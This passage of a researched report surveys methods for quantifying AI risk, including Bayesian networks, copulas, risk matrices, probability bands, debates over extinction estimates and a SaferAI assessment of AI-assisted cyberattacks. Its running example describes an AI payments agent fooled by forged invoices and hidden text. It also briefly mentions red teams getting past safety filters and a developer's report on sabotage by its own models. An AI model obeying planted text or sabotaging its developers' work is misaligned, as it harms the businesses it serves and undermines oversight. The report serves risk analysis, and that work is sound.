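Ten causes then require 11 numbers. The shortcut fails if the causes reinforce each other, for example if the agent trusts hidden text only when it recognises the supplier.

A missing arrow is also an assumption, because it rules out a direct influence. Touzet and colleagues warn that such assumptions are hard to validate fully. In the payments network, only the forgers' tools connect the agent to the reviewer. If the agent attaches a persuasive note to each invoice it approves, the network needs an arrow from the agent to the reviewer.

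Standard networks cannot contain loops, because each variable's probabilities must depend only on variables that come before it. A forger who edits a rejected invoice and tries again creates a loop: the reviewer's decision affects the next forgery, which affects the reviewer's next decision. Modellers can unroll the loop by giving each week its own copy of the variables, so that this week's rejections influence next week's forgeries. Jackson and colleagues note that this is feasible but greatly increases the number of parameters. The alternative is to keep a static network and revise it often, but participants in their workshop doubted that the small field of AI risk modelling could keep up.

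### Copulas

Sometimes an analyst knows that two quantities tend to rise together but not why. A copula can describe such a relationship without any claim about causes. It is a function $C$ that joins the separate distributions of two quantities into a joint one:

$$P(X \le x,\; Y \le y) = C\big(F_X(x),\, F_Y(y)\big),$$

where $F_X(x)$ is the probability that $X$ is at most $x$, and $F_Y(y)$ is the same for $Y$. The analyst can estimate each distribution first and then choose how strongly to link them.

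In the payments example, the separate failure rates of 10% and 25% are compatible with a joint rate anywhere from 0 to 10%. The most familiar copula is the Gaussian, whose pattern of dependence is based on the bell curve. With a correlation of 0.2 it gives a joint rate of 3.7%, the same as the network, and with 0.5 it gives 5.9%. The company would need records of how often the two fail together to know which correlation to use.

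Two copulas with the same correlation can differ in how often the worst values coincide, so even the right correlation doesn't determine that frequency. A copula also cannot estimate the effects of interventions, such as how much the company would save if the police shut down the sellers of strong tools, because a correlation contains no information about tools. The network can estimate that saving.

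Perrier's simulation of the invented delivery business uses copulas and Markov chains, in which the outcome of each stage depends on the stage before. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling correlations takes much more work as parameters are added, since five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten have 45. Each correlation is another uncertain number, and the added uncertainty may outweigh the benefit. For a small model, including one shared cause, such as the AI system's general capability, may be better than estimating dozens of separate correlations.

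### Networks for setting cyber risk thresholds

Several AI developers have published thresholds beyond which a model's hacking ability would require extra safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these thresholds and found that most are yes-or-no cut-offs that use vague terms such as "meaningful" uplift. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach due to AI. Among the few exceptions, the developer Magic refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and an early OpenAI framework used a doubling of attackers' productivity, a criterion the company later dropped.

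They propose replacing the cut-offs with a Bayesian network. Its final node would be the threshold, and the network would give a probability for each of its states, such as low, medium, high and intolerable. Modellers would break the threshold down into measurable variables, draw arrows between them and fill in the probability tables from tests, incident records and expert opinion. They would treat each expert's estimate as an imaginary data set whose size reflects the expert's confidence, much as Beta(10, 90) counts as a hundred tests. When a new model or attack appeared, the modellers would enter the evidence and read off the new probabilities.

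Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The sample threshold is whether AI has changed attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. One of the threshold's six parts is social engineering, the manipulation of people, which includes phishing. The variables for the attack include the AI's command of language, the credibility of the message and the type of attacker. The variables for the defenders are the detection rate and how quickly they adapt. The final variable in the example network is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

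The evidence is varied. Heiding and colleagues (2024) found that 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails from a fully automated AI system. The rate was about the same for emails by human experts, and 12% for traditional phishing. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier. Jackson and colleagues also match each variable to the kinds of evidence that could inform it, such as red-teaming for content filters and black-market prices for automated attack tools.

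But they did not calculate the probability of crossing the threshold. The phishing network is an illustration, and they acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities, which is most of the work in such a calculation. For example, one cannot tell from the number of attacks how many used AI. They also caution that the companies that publish industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing because they sell defences.

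Even the better evidence is hard to combine. Heiding and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails. If a filter based on it let through the other 2.75% and people clicked on 54% of those, about 1.5% of the attacks would succeed. This calculation repeats the mistake in the payments example by treating the two rates as independent, when emails that fool the filter may also be more convincing to people. A network could represent this dependence, but someone would have to measure it in an experiment.

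Without historical data, a Monte Carlo simulation can use distributions supplied by experts, and a Bayesian network needs the same experts. Jackson and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they recommend networks partly because simulation typically needs historical data. The two methods also work together, since modellers often use random draws to calculate a network's results. The real advantages of a network are that it makes assumptions about dependence explicit and can take in new evidence at any node.

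### Small and noisy data

Lemiesa, Pal and Siegel (2025) raise a more basic objection in *AI on Small and Noisy Data Is Ineffective for ICS Cyber Risk*, a paper for the 2025 Winter Simulation Conference. They argue that Bayesian networks do not work with the kind of incident data that operators of industrial control systems (ICS), such as those in power grids, have.

They built a Bayesian network with more than 20 nodes from a diagram of the steps by which an intruder could take over a computer on a small network. They then added random noise to the probability tables of selected nodes, as a saboteur might, and ran 1,000 simulations for each way of choosing the nodes. To measure the error, they used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and heavily penalises a near-zero probability for something that does happen. The errors varied widely, and their range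 was about twice as large for a node that joined several attack paths as for two others. They conclude that even a small amount of noise makes such a network unreliable for detecting intruders.

However, the noise does not look small. Half of the experiment drew it from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, although probabilities only run from 0 to 1. Adding this noise directly to a probability of 50% would push it below 0% or above 100% about 62% of the time. Lemiesa and colleagues do not mention scaling the noise down. The other half used a distribution with such a heavy tail that its mean is infinite, though they describe the mean as finite.

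Lemiesa and colleagues also present a formula that gives an upper bound on the number of clean data points a network needs. For 20 yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each, an allowed error of 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 55 million. Fewer may be enough, and the researchers say that far smaller samples usually give fairly good results for known types of incident.

Their statistical method also limits the result. They estimate the tables by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that best fit the data and uses no prior. After five clean tests of the payments agent, maximum likelihood would put its failure rate at zero, and every path through the agent would appear impossible. With the prior Beta(1, 9), the estimate would be 6.7%. Lemiesa and colleagues avoid priors because managers of industrial systems have little confidence in their own, but accept that priors work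 better on small, noisy data where people have relevant experience, as in ordinary office IT.

The experiment does not show that Bayesian methods fail on small data in general, but the worry behind it still applies to AI. Lemiesa and colleagues expect the most trouble with large networks and previously unseen attacks, and an assessment of advanced AI often involves both. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe similarly worried that a detailed model built on sparse data would look more accurate than it is.

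Henrion and colleagues found nearly the opposite in medicine. They took three networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, with 42 to 245 nodes, and added noise to the log-odds of each probability, $\log_{10}[p/(1-p)]$, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. Even at the lowest noise level, a typical error would turn 10% into either 1.1% or 53%. Yet the average probability that the networks assigned to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly, except at the highest noise level, where some kinds of noise caused a sharp drop.

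They offer two explanations. Averaging over many cases hides errors that cancel out, and many test results usually bring the probability of a diagnosis close to 0 or 100%, where noise hardly changes it. Both explanations offer little reassurance to someone estimating the chance of a single AI catastrophe from a handful of tests. The test cases also came from the medical model itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the arrows are wrong.

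The two studies measured different things, and the difference matters in the payments network. Suppose the analyst's estimates of the agent's two failure rates are both twice the true figures, which are 9% and 1%. If the agent obeys a forgery, strong tools are still 90% likely, because only the ratio of the two rates affects the diagnosis. But expected payouts are 0.74 a year, half the original estimate. A network built on rough guesses may therefore be good at identifying the likely cause of an incident but poor at estimating how often incidents will happen. A risk threshold depends on that frequency, so a network used to set one needs better data than a network used to explain incidents.

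## Ratings and bands in place of exact numbers

The payments company could at least base part of its network on test results. For many AI risks, an assessor has even less evidence. Instead of estimating an exact number, the assessor can call the risk "possible" and the damage "major", or put the probability in a wide band such as 1% to 10%. This is quick, and it avoids precision that the evidence can't support. But ratings introduce their own errors, especially when people use them to rank risks.

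### Risk matrices and scores

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The assessor rates a risk on both scales, finds the cell where the ratings meet and reads off a priority. The British government does this in its National Risk Register, which covers threats from pandemics to cyberattacks. Touzet and colleagues use the register as their example of semi-quantitative estimation. For each threat, officials describe a reasonable worst case and place it in one of five categories for likelihood and one of five for impact. Each likelihood category covers a range of probabilities: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. The impact categories are only ranked, so an impact of 4 is worse than 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

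*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends matrices to AI developers, because they are easy to use and let a company compare AI catastrophes with its other risks. It also warns that priority rankings can mislead people into invalid comparisons.

Multiplying likelihood and severity ratings can give very different risks the same score. The sample scales in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) rate likelihood from 1 (below 1%) to 5 (above 90%) and severity from 1 (mild inconvenience) to 5 (a death, or damage above $10 million). A nearly certain mild inconvenience scores 5 × 1 = 5. A 0.9% chance of one death also scores 1 × 5 = 5, and so does a 0.9% chance of a million deaths, because any number of deaths gets a severity rating of 5. The scales therefore can't distinguish between the very worst outcomes, which is mostly what an assessor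 of advanced AI wants to do.

People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, cites an analysis by Hubbard that found 75% of answers on five-point scales are 3 or 4. If that held independently for likelihood and severity, 56% of all risks would score 9, 12 or 16. *Risk management*, a review of risk matrices in the oil industry, lists this "centering bias" among their known deficiencies.

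### Cox's objections

The best-known critique of matrices is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Suppose the payments company's directors keep a matrix for all its risks, in which "possible" means a chance of 10% to 50%, "likely" means a chance above 50%, and "major" means a loss of $1 million to $10 million.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse flood | 11% | $1.1 million | Possible, major | $121,000 |
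| Failed software contract | 49% | $9.9 million | Possible, major | $4,851,000 |
| Lawsuit | 51% | $1.1 million | Likely, major | $561,000 |

The flood and the software contract fall in the same cell of the matrix, although the contract's expected loss is 40 times as large. Cox calls this range compression. The matrix also ranks the lawsuit above the contract, although the lawsuit's expected loss is less than an eighth of the contract's. Kaplan and Garrick would object to ranking by expected loss at all, but their risk curves wouldn't support the matrix's ranking either, because the contract is almost as likely to fail as the lawsuit is to succeed and would cost nine times as much.

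Cox concludes that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

The results are even worse when the more likely risks are also the less damaging ones, as with most kinds of fraud. A simple matrix might split likelihood at 50% and loss at $500,000, rating a risk "medium" if it is above one of the lines and "low" if it is below both. A 60% chance of losing $150,000 and a 15% chance of losing $600,000 are then both medium, with expected losses of $90,000. A 40% chance of losing $350,000 is low, even though its expected loss of $140,000 is the largest of the three. Tossing a coin would rank it correctly against each of the others half the time, which is why Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless". Data on infections from tainted blood transfusions confirm that the problem occurs in real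 cases, though its practical effect there was limited.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* points out that a rating also depends on how finely the assessor describes the risk. A 55% chance of a major loss is rated "likely". If the assessor splits it into two independent ways the loss could happen, each with a 33% chance, both are rated only "possible", and the directors may stop worrying even though the overall risk has not changed.

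*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) concludes that assessors should replace matrices with full quantification, using numerical ranges and probability distributions. This is good advice for the flood, the lawsuit and the contract, where somebody evidently had numbers before turning them into words. It is less helpful where nobody has numbers. An analyst who invents a distribution for an unprecedented AI failure avoids Cox's errors but makes the ones Ferson describes, in which hidden assumptions replace missing data.

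### What people mean by "unlikely"

In 1951, American intelligence officials warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved the phrase, what odds they'd had in mind. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

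Defining the words does not ensure that people read them the same way. Eight to Late cites research by Budescu and colleagues, who found that people's interpretations varied hugely even when they had specific guidelines on what the words meant.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, publishes such a key. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Unlike most risk matrices, the IPCC's system also includes a separate rating of confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality and amount of the evidence and how well it agrees.

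The payments agent example shows why this is useful. Two experts gave the same likelihood for its failure rate but with different confidence, so the same test results changed one expert's estimate much more than the other's. In the IPCC's terms, the company's analyst might report that a payout over $500,000 next year is very unlikely (about 6%), with low confidence because the figure depends heavily on one investigator's view of the reviewer. The number in brackets is easy to add and saves readers from looking up the key.

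### A method built on orders of magnitude

Instead of words or exact numbers, assessors can use bands whose upper limit is at least ten times the lower. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) bases a whole assessment on such bands. The assessor picks one feature of an AI system, such as a capability or an area of knowledge, and asks what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be and nothing else changed. The assessor then writes a scenario, chooses a severity level and a likelihood level, and enters both in a spreadsheet, which converts them into a risk level from 0 to 9.

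| Severity level | Name | Deaths, at least | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2 | Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| HSL-3 | Severe | 700 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| HSL-4 | Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| HSL-5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| HSL-6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | Nuclear war between major powers |

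The thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding. The upper limit of level $n$ is

$$\text{HSL}(n) = \text{Round}\left(\prod_{k=8}^{n+7} F_k\right),$$

where $F_8 = 21$, $F_9 = 34$ and so on. This gives 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270. The gaps widen as harm grows, which Wisakanto and colleagues justify by the way harm from AI could cascade through society. The Fibonacci numbers themselves have no special significance, and they chose the starting point to get practical thresholds.

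The levels also cover financial losses, lost jobs, environmental damage and social disruption. They pair one death with $10 million in damage, 20 deaths with $200 million and 700 with $7 billion, which treats each death as equivalent to $10 million. Any scale that combines different harms needs an exchange rate like this, but a reader who sees only "HSL-3" won't know that the assessor has accepted one.

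The likelihood levels are simpler. LL-8 covers probabilities from 10% to 100%, LL-7 covers 1% to 10%, and each level below is ten times less likely, down to LL-1 at around one in 100 million. LL-0 is for events less likely than one in a trillion, and no level covers the probabilities between LL-1 and LL-0. Assessors state the period the probability applies to, such as one year or five.

For a complex scenario, assessors estimate the steps and combine them. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for misuse with three factors:

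$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm occurs} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

In the payments example, the analyst applies this to the bank-details fraud. The chance that forgers have an AI tool good enough to imitate a supplier's letters is 50%. If they have it, the chance that they use it to try to change a supplier's details at this company is 20%. If they try, the chance that the agent accepts the change and nobody telephones the supplier is 20%. The product is 2%, which belongs in LL-7. If the analyst had known only that each factor was between 10% and 100%, the product could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, a range of three levels. Bands are therefore reasonable for reporting a result, but calculating with them loses too much precision.

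The severity scale begins at $10 million, so the analyst can't use it to rate a fraud that would cost this company $1 million. The analyst would have to make a scale that starts lower.

Assessors must also record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases and how sensitive the result is to each important assumption. If a red team gets past a safety filter 30% of the time, for example, the assessor notes the test conditions and treats the result as partial evidence for that step. In the payments company's log, the entry for the third factor would include the assumption that staff often skip the telephone call. If an audit later shows that they almost always make it, assessors can cut that factor from 20% to 2% without repeating the rest of the assessment. The total then falls to 0.2%, or LL-6.

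### Which objections the bands meet

Numerical bands largely solve the problem of ambiguous words. Two assessors who choose LL-5 commit to the same range, and a third can show if they were wrong. The scale is wide enough to distinguish a plane crash from a world war, and reviewers can use the log to dispute a rating.

Ratings and bands don't solve range compression. A 1% chance of 3.5 million deaths and a 10% chance of nearly 500 million both fall under HSL-5 and LL-7, though their expected deaths differ by a factor of more than 1,400. The directors' matrix, with a factor of 40, distinguishes risks far better. Ratings and bands can also produce ranking errors. An 11% chance of 3.6 million deaths gets a risk level of 9, while a 99% chance of 3.4 million gets an 8, even though its expected deaths are more than eight times higher.

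Wisakanto and colleagues compare their bands to probability bounds analysis, the method that Ferson favours. The comparison is fair for the severity and likelihood bands, which give sound limits. But the last step turns the two ranges into a single digit and discards the limits that Ferson's method would keep.

Risk levels are also hard to combine across scenarios. The spreadsheet reports the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so a long list of minor scenarios doesn't dilute a serious one as it would in an average. But fifty separate scenarios at level 5 then look no worse than one. When team members' estimates differ, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that still seems well justified. This is sensible for deciding what to investigate but less so for comparing two AI systems, because a larger or more imaginative team will tend to produce a higher rating.

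Some of the examples meant to calibrate assessors are in the wrong band. The likelihood table puts a straight flush in poker at LL-5 and four of a kind at LL-4, but their odds are about 1 in 70,000 and 1 in 4,000, so the two should change places. These mistakes are easy to fix, and Wisakanto and colleagues describe the spreadsheet as an early version in initial user testing. They also accept that the results may not be perfectly reproducible, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems right for a first survey of many poorly understood risks.

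### How AI companies state risk

AI companies mostly describe risk in words and capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". It defines severe harm in numbers, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no limit on the probability of such harm. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models described the risk as very low but not completely negligible. That could mean one in 500 or one in five million, which differ by a factor of 10,000.

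*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which would allow all of them to lower their standards together.

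The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, and their criteria follow a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the raters. They also assessed what companies promise in writing, and a company may have internal estimates that it does not publish. The companies could score considerably higher by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion, but they would still reach only 54% overall and 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas.

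Developers may also have a legal reason to stay vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk than a promise to keep the yearly chance of a thousand deaths below 0.01%.

### The dispute over extinction probabilities

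Some staff at the same companies give much more specific estimates when they speak for themselves. On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that he also said current risks were low. The post, which came just after a colleague had resigned with a warning of their own, revived an old argument about "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for such estimates.

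Critics objected more to the number than to the warning. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argued that the 10% sounds scientific and so adds authority to a wild claim. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that an epidemiologist giving odds during the COVID pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms, but that nothing comparable exists for extinction by AI. Gold accepted that probabilities can help people compare and update their own beliefs, but thought that people who warn the public should not use probabilities.

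*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) explains why even a sincere estimate might mislead listeners. Most probabilities people encounter, such as rain forecasts and surgical odds, come from a well-understood procedure, so people assume an expert's number does too. A client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05% chance of ruin would be angry to learn that the number was a guess, even an honest one.

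Gold also complains that Hubinger has less than a decade of professional experience. This is Gold's weakest point, because more experience doesn't seem to produce a better method. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance at 10% to 20% but told CNN that anybody who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

The published figures support Hinton's view of them. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a range of 10% to 25%, according to *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes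 Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026). That range is far narrower than the disagreement among well-informed people, so it can hardly reflect all the uncertainty.

People also drop the conditions attached to a number when they repeat it. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's ten-year estimate correctly, then restates it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, which is a much stronger claim.

Numbers can reveal disagreements that words hide. Gold writes that "of course AI poses serious risks", and Hubinger would agree. They seem to share a view, much like Kent's colleagues with their "serious possibility", until Hubinger gives a number. Harford (2026) recalls in *The problem with P(doom)* that Tetlock found many expert forecasters too vague to be held to account, and that his remedy was an objective measure and a deadline. Hubinger's sentence has both, but Harford says that waiting for the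 deadline isn't a satisfactory test when the prediction is that everyone dies. Survival until 2036 also wouldn't refute an estimate of 10%.

People can also use numbers to weigh stakes. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers is unsure how likely extinction is, but reasons that if mathematicians could reduce its probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This argument requires an estimate of the reduction but not of the overall risk. However, nobody knows how to measure a reduction of that size either.

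Harford doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to start a conversation about policy. He describes planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to what form computers would take. They could have forecast demand accurately and still not foreseen laptops. This is a good argument against giving a probability without a scenario, but it is weaker when the probability is attached to one.

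Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is very worried about AI but has some sympathy for keeping speculative probabilities out of policy. Cotra suspects that looser standards of evidence are more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI rules. But scientific consensus can take decades, and AI may not allow that much time. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, perhaps eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. Cotra hopes that faster research can produce enough agreement to justify serious technical standards.

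The IPCC's practice would address much of the critics' complaint. Hubinger could have written that he puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, with very low confidence, and that the figure is his personal judgement, not the output of a model. Readers would then know what kind of number it was, though still not whether to believe it.

Bands are of limited help here because the size of the harm almost fixes the rating, and even very strong evidence that extinction is unlikely would do little to lower it. On the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, extinction within ten years gets the top risk level of 9 at any probability above 1%, so Hubinger and a critic who thinks the chance is 2% would give it the same rating. A sceptic who put the chance at one in 50 million would still have to rate it 6, the same level as a 5% chance of an accident that kills a thousand people.

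## A full combined assessment of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published an assessment that combines nearly all the methods described so far. Murray and colleagues estimated how much more damage cyberattacks do each year when the attackers use AI. They chose scenarios, split each one into factors, estimated the risk without AI, picked indicators of AI capability, asked experts how each factor changes with those indicators, and combined the answers by simulation. They made estimates for the best AI available in October 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in their benchmarks. The October 2025 estimates are now out of date, but the method is still worth following because few AI assessments go all the way from a list of possible attacks to an estimate of the damage in dollars.

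### Choosing nine scenarios

The team defined each attack by its actor, target and type. It ranked actors on a five-level scale of operational capacity from the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). The team favoured combinations that were common in past attacks. It dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic cases, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

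| Scenario | Attacker | Estimated yearly damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect invoice payments | OC1 | Higher, with the largest increase |
| Data theft and extortion | OC2 | Higher |
| Theft and resale of login details | OC2 | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | OC3 | Lower |
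| Sabotage of a mid-size power utility | OC4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large power utility | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage against an arms manufacturer | OC5 | Lower |

Damage went up in seven of the nine scenarios, but the team had picked all nine partly because it expected AI to help attackers. The count is therefore weak evidence of what share of all cybercrime AI makes worse.

### Splitting an attack into factors

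For each scenario, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. The team took the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, and included a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. With $s_i$ for success at step $i$, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

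$$P(s) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

The event tree in the payments example has the same form, but the questions for the experts mentioned only the previous step. That is enough if the experts remember that an attacker who has reached step six has already passed the first five. An expert who pictures an average attacker at every step will probably overestimate how hard the later steps are, because the attackers who get that far are better than average.

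Murray and colleagues assume that a failed step ends the attack, so nobody estimated what happens after one. The network therefore can't be used to calculate how likely an attacker who succeeds at one step is to succeed at another, as the payments network could be used to reason back from a fooled agent to the forger's tools. They accept this limit because they need only the overall chance of success. They also treat each step as all or nothing, although criminals who copy a company's files but fail to lock its computers can still demand money.

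### The baseline without AI

The baseline describes attackers who have no AI, or AI too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task. For ransomware against small companies, the team's best estimates were 10 criminal groups, 200 attacks a year by each, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success:

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8 \text{ million} \approx \$102 \text{ million a year.}$$

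The damage consists of $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, which assumes that 30% of victims pay. Two sources supported the 30% figure, but the security company Sophos found 56% in a survey, perhaps because it asked companies about their worst incident.

The team checked whether criminals could plausibly earn this much. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 for each of its ten members before costs. If everyone in the business earned as much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, compared with the $813 million that the analytics company Chainalysis counted for 2024. This makes the ransom estimate more plausible, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage. The check does not test the recovery cost, which comes from another Sophos survey.

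### Benchmarks as risk indicators

To link this baseline to AI, the team needed a measure of capability that would also work for future models. It looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model do the grading. It also wanted benchmarks on which the best AI systems still scored well below the maximum.

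The team settled on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) has 40 flaws from 25 real software systems, for which people had received rewards of between $10 and $30,485. The rewards were a poor guide to difficulty, so the team had language models rank the tasks in four ways and merged the rankings.

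The network represents an AI system by the hardest task it can solve, and the experts assume that it can also solve every easier task. This assumption didn't hold for the coding agent with the best BountyBench result the team knew of, 12.5%. The agent had solved five tasks, numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in a difficulty ranking of 47. The team added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. The agent had solved only two of those, along with three ranked much harder, so the ranking evidently doesn't match how difficult the tasks were for this agent.

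The human experts had considered only five of the tasks, so the team used the hardest of these that fell below number 14. The paper gives that task's rank as 13 in the text but 16 in a table. If 16 is right, the rule should have picked task 3, and the human estimates for late 2025 assume too capable an AI. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect, and they expected their figures to understate what the best AI of the time could do because the public leaderboard was out of date.

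Several factors had no suitable benchmark. The team tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench, though it said the two are probably not closely related. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, although the largest estimated increase was in phishing. The simulated experts gave sensible reasons for that increase, such as AI's skill at writing personal emails, but they could have given the same reasons without any benchmark.

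### Combining the estimates

Human experts estimated the factors for ransomware against small companies, and simulated experts estimated them for the other scenarios. Each run of the team's simulation draws all its inputs from one expert, which affects the average as well as the range. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none. Runs using the first expert would put damage at 16 times the baseline, and runs using the second would leave it unchanged, for an average of 8.5 times the baseline. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be only $1.5^4$, or about 5 times the baseline.

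Because the factors multiply, the team could divide the total change among them by taking logarithms. If a factor rises from $B_i$ without AI to $U_i$ with it, its share is

$$\frac{\ln(U_i/B_i)}{\sum_j |\ln(U_j/B_j)|}.$$

In the payments example, 20 forgers send 10 invoices each. Each invoice has a 0.5% chance of success, and the average payout is $154,000. Suppose a new AI tool brings in 10 more forgers, lets every forger send 15 invoices and raises the chance of success to 0.8%. The expected loss rises from $154,000 to about $554,000 a year. The extra forgers and the extra invoices each account for about 32% of the rise, and the better forgeries account for about 37%. The average payout has not changed, so its share is zero.

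### Results for late 2025 and at saturation

The team found that no single factor drove the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor, and the reasons given in the simulated experts' responses were that attackers have limited infrastructure and fear the police. AI raised the chance of success in seven of the nine scenarios (all except data theft and espionage).

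In the two scenarios where total damage fell, the simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. If the baseline range has a long upper tail and the new one does not, the mean falls even when the best guess stays the same. At least part of the apparent benefit to large companies and arms manufacturers is therefore an artefact of the change in range shape.

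The team also estimated the damage if attackers had AI that solved every benchmark task. Total risk was again higher than with the AI of late 2025. For the large power utility, the simulated experts thought that the 2025 AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated attacks, but that the more capable AI probably could. For the small-company ransomware scenario, the team published the simulated experts' ranges.

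| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, late-2025 AI | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Chance of success, saturation | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Yearly damage, late-2025 AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Yearly damage, saturation | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $102 million baseline is the product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided curve whose average is much higher. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. The two methods can give very different results. For late-2025 AI, multiplying the most likely values of the individual steps gives an 11% chance of success, while the most likely value in the simulation is 1.6%.

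For late 2025, the top of the damage range is about 200 times the bottom. Mengesha and colleagues' rule is to abstain when a range spans more than two orders of magnitude, so under that rule the team should have given no estimate. Murray and colleagues report that uncertainty grows with AI capability. The range here does widen in dollars, but the ratio of top to bottom falls to about 96 at saturation, which is odd for a capability that nobody had yet seen. The human experts' ranges widened as capability rose, which makes more sense, and the experts expected much larger increases in damage.

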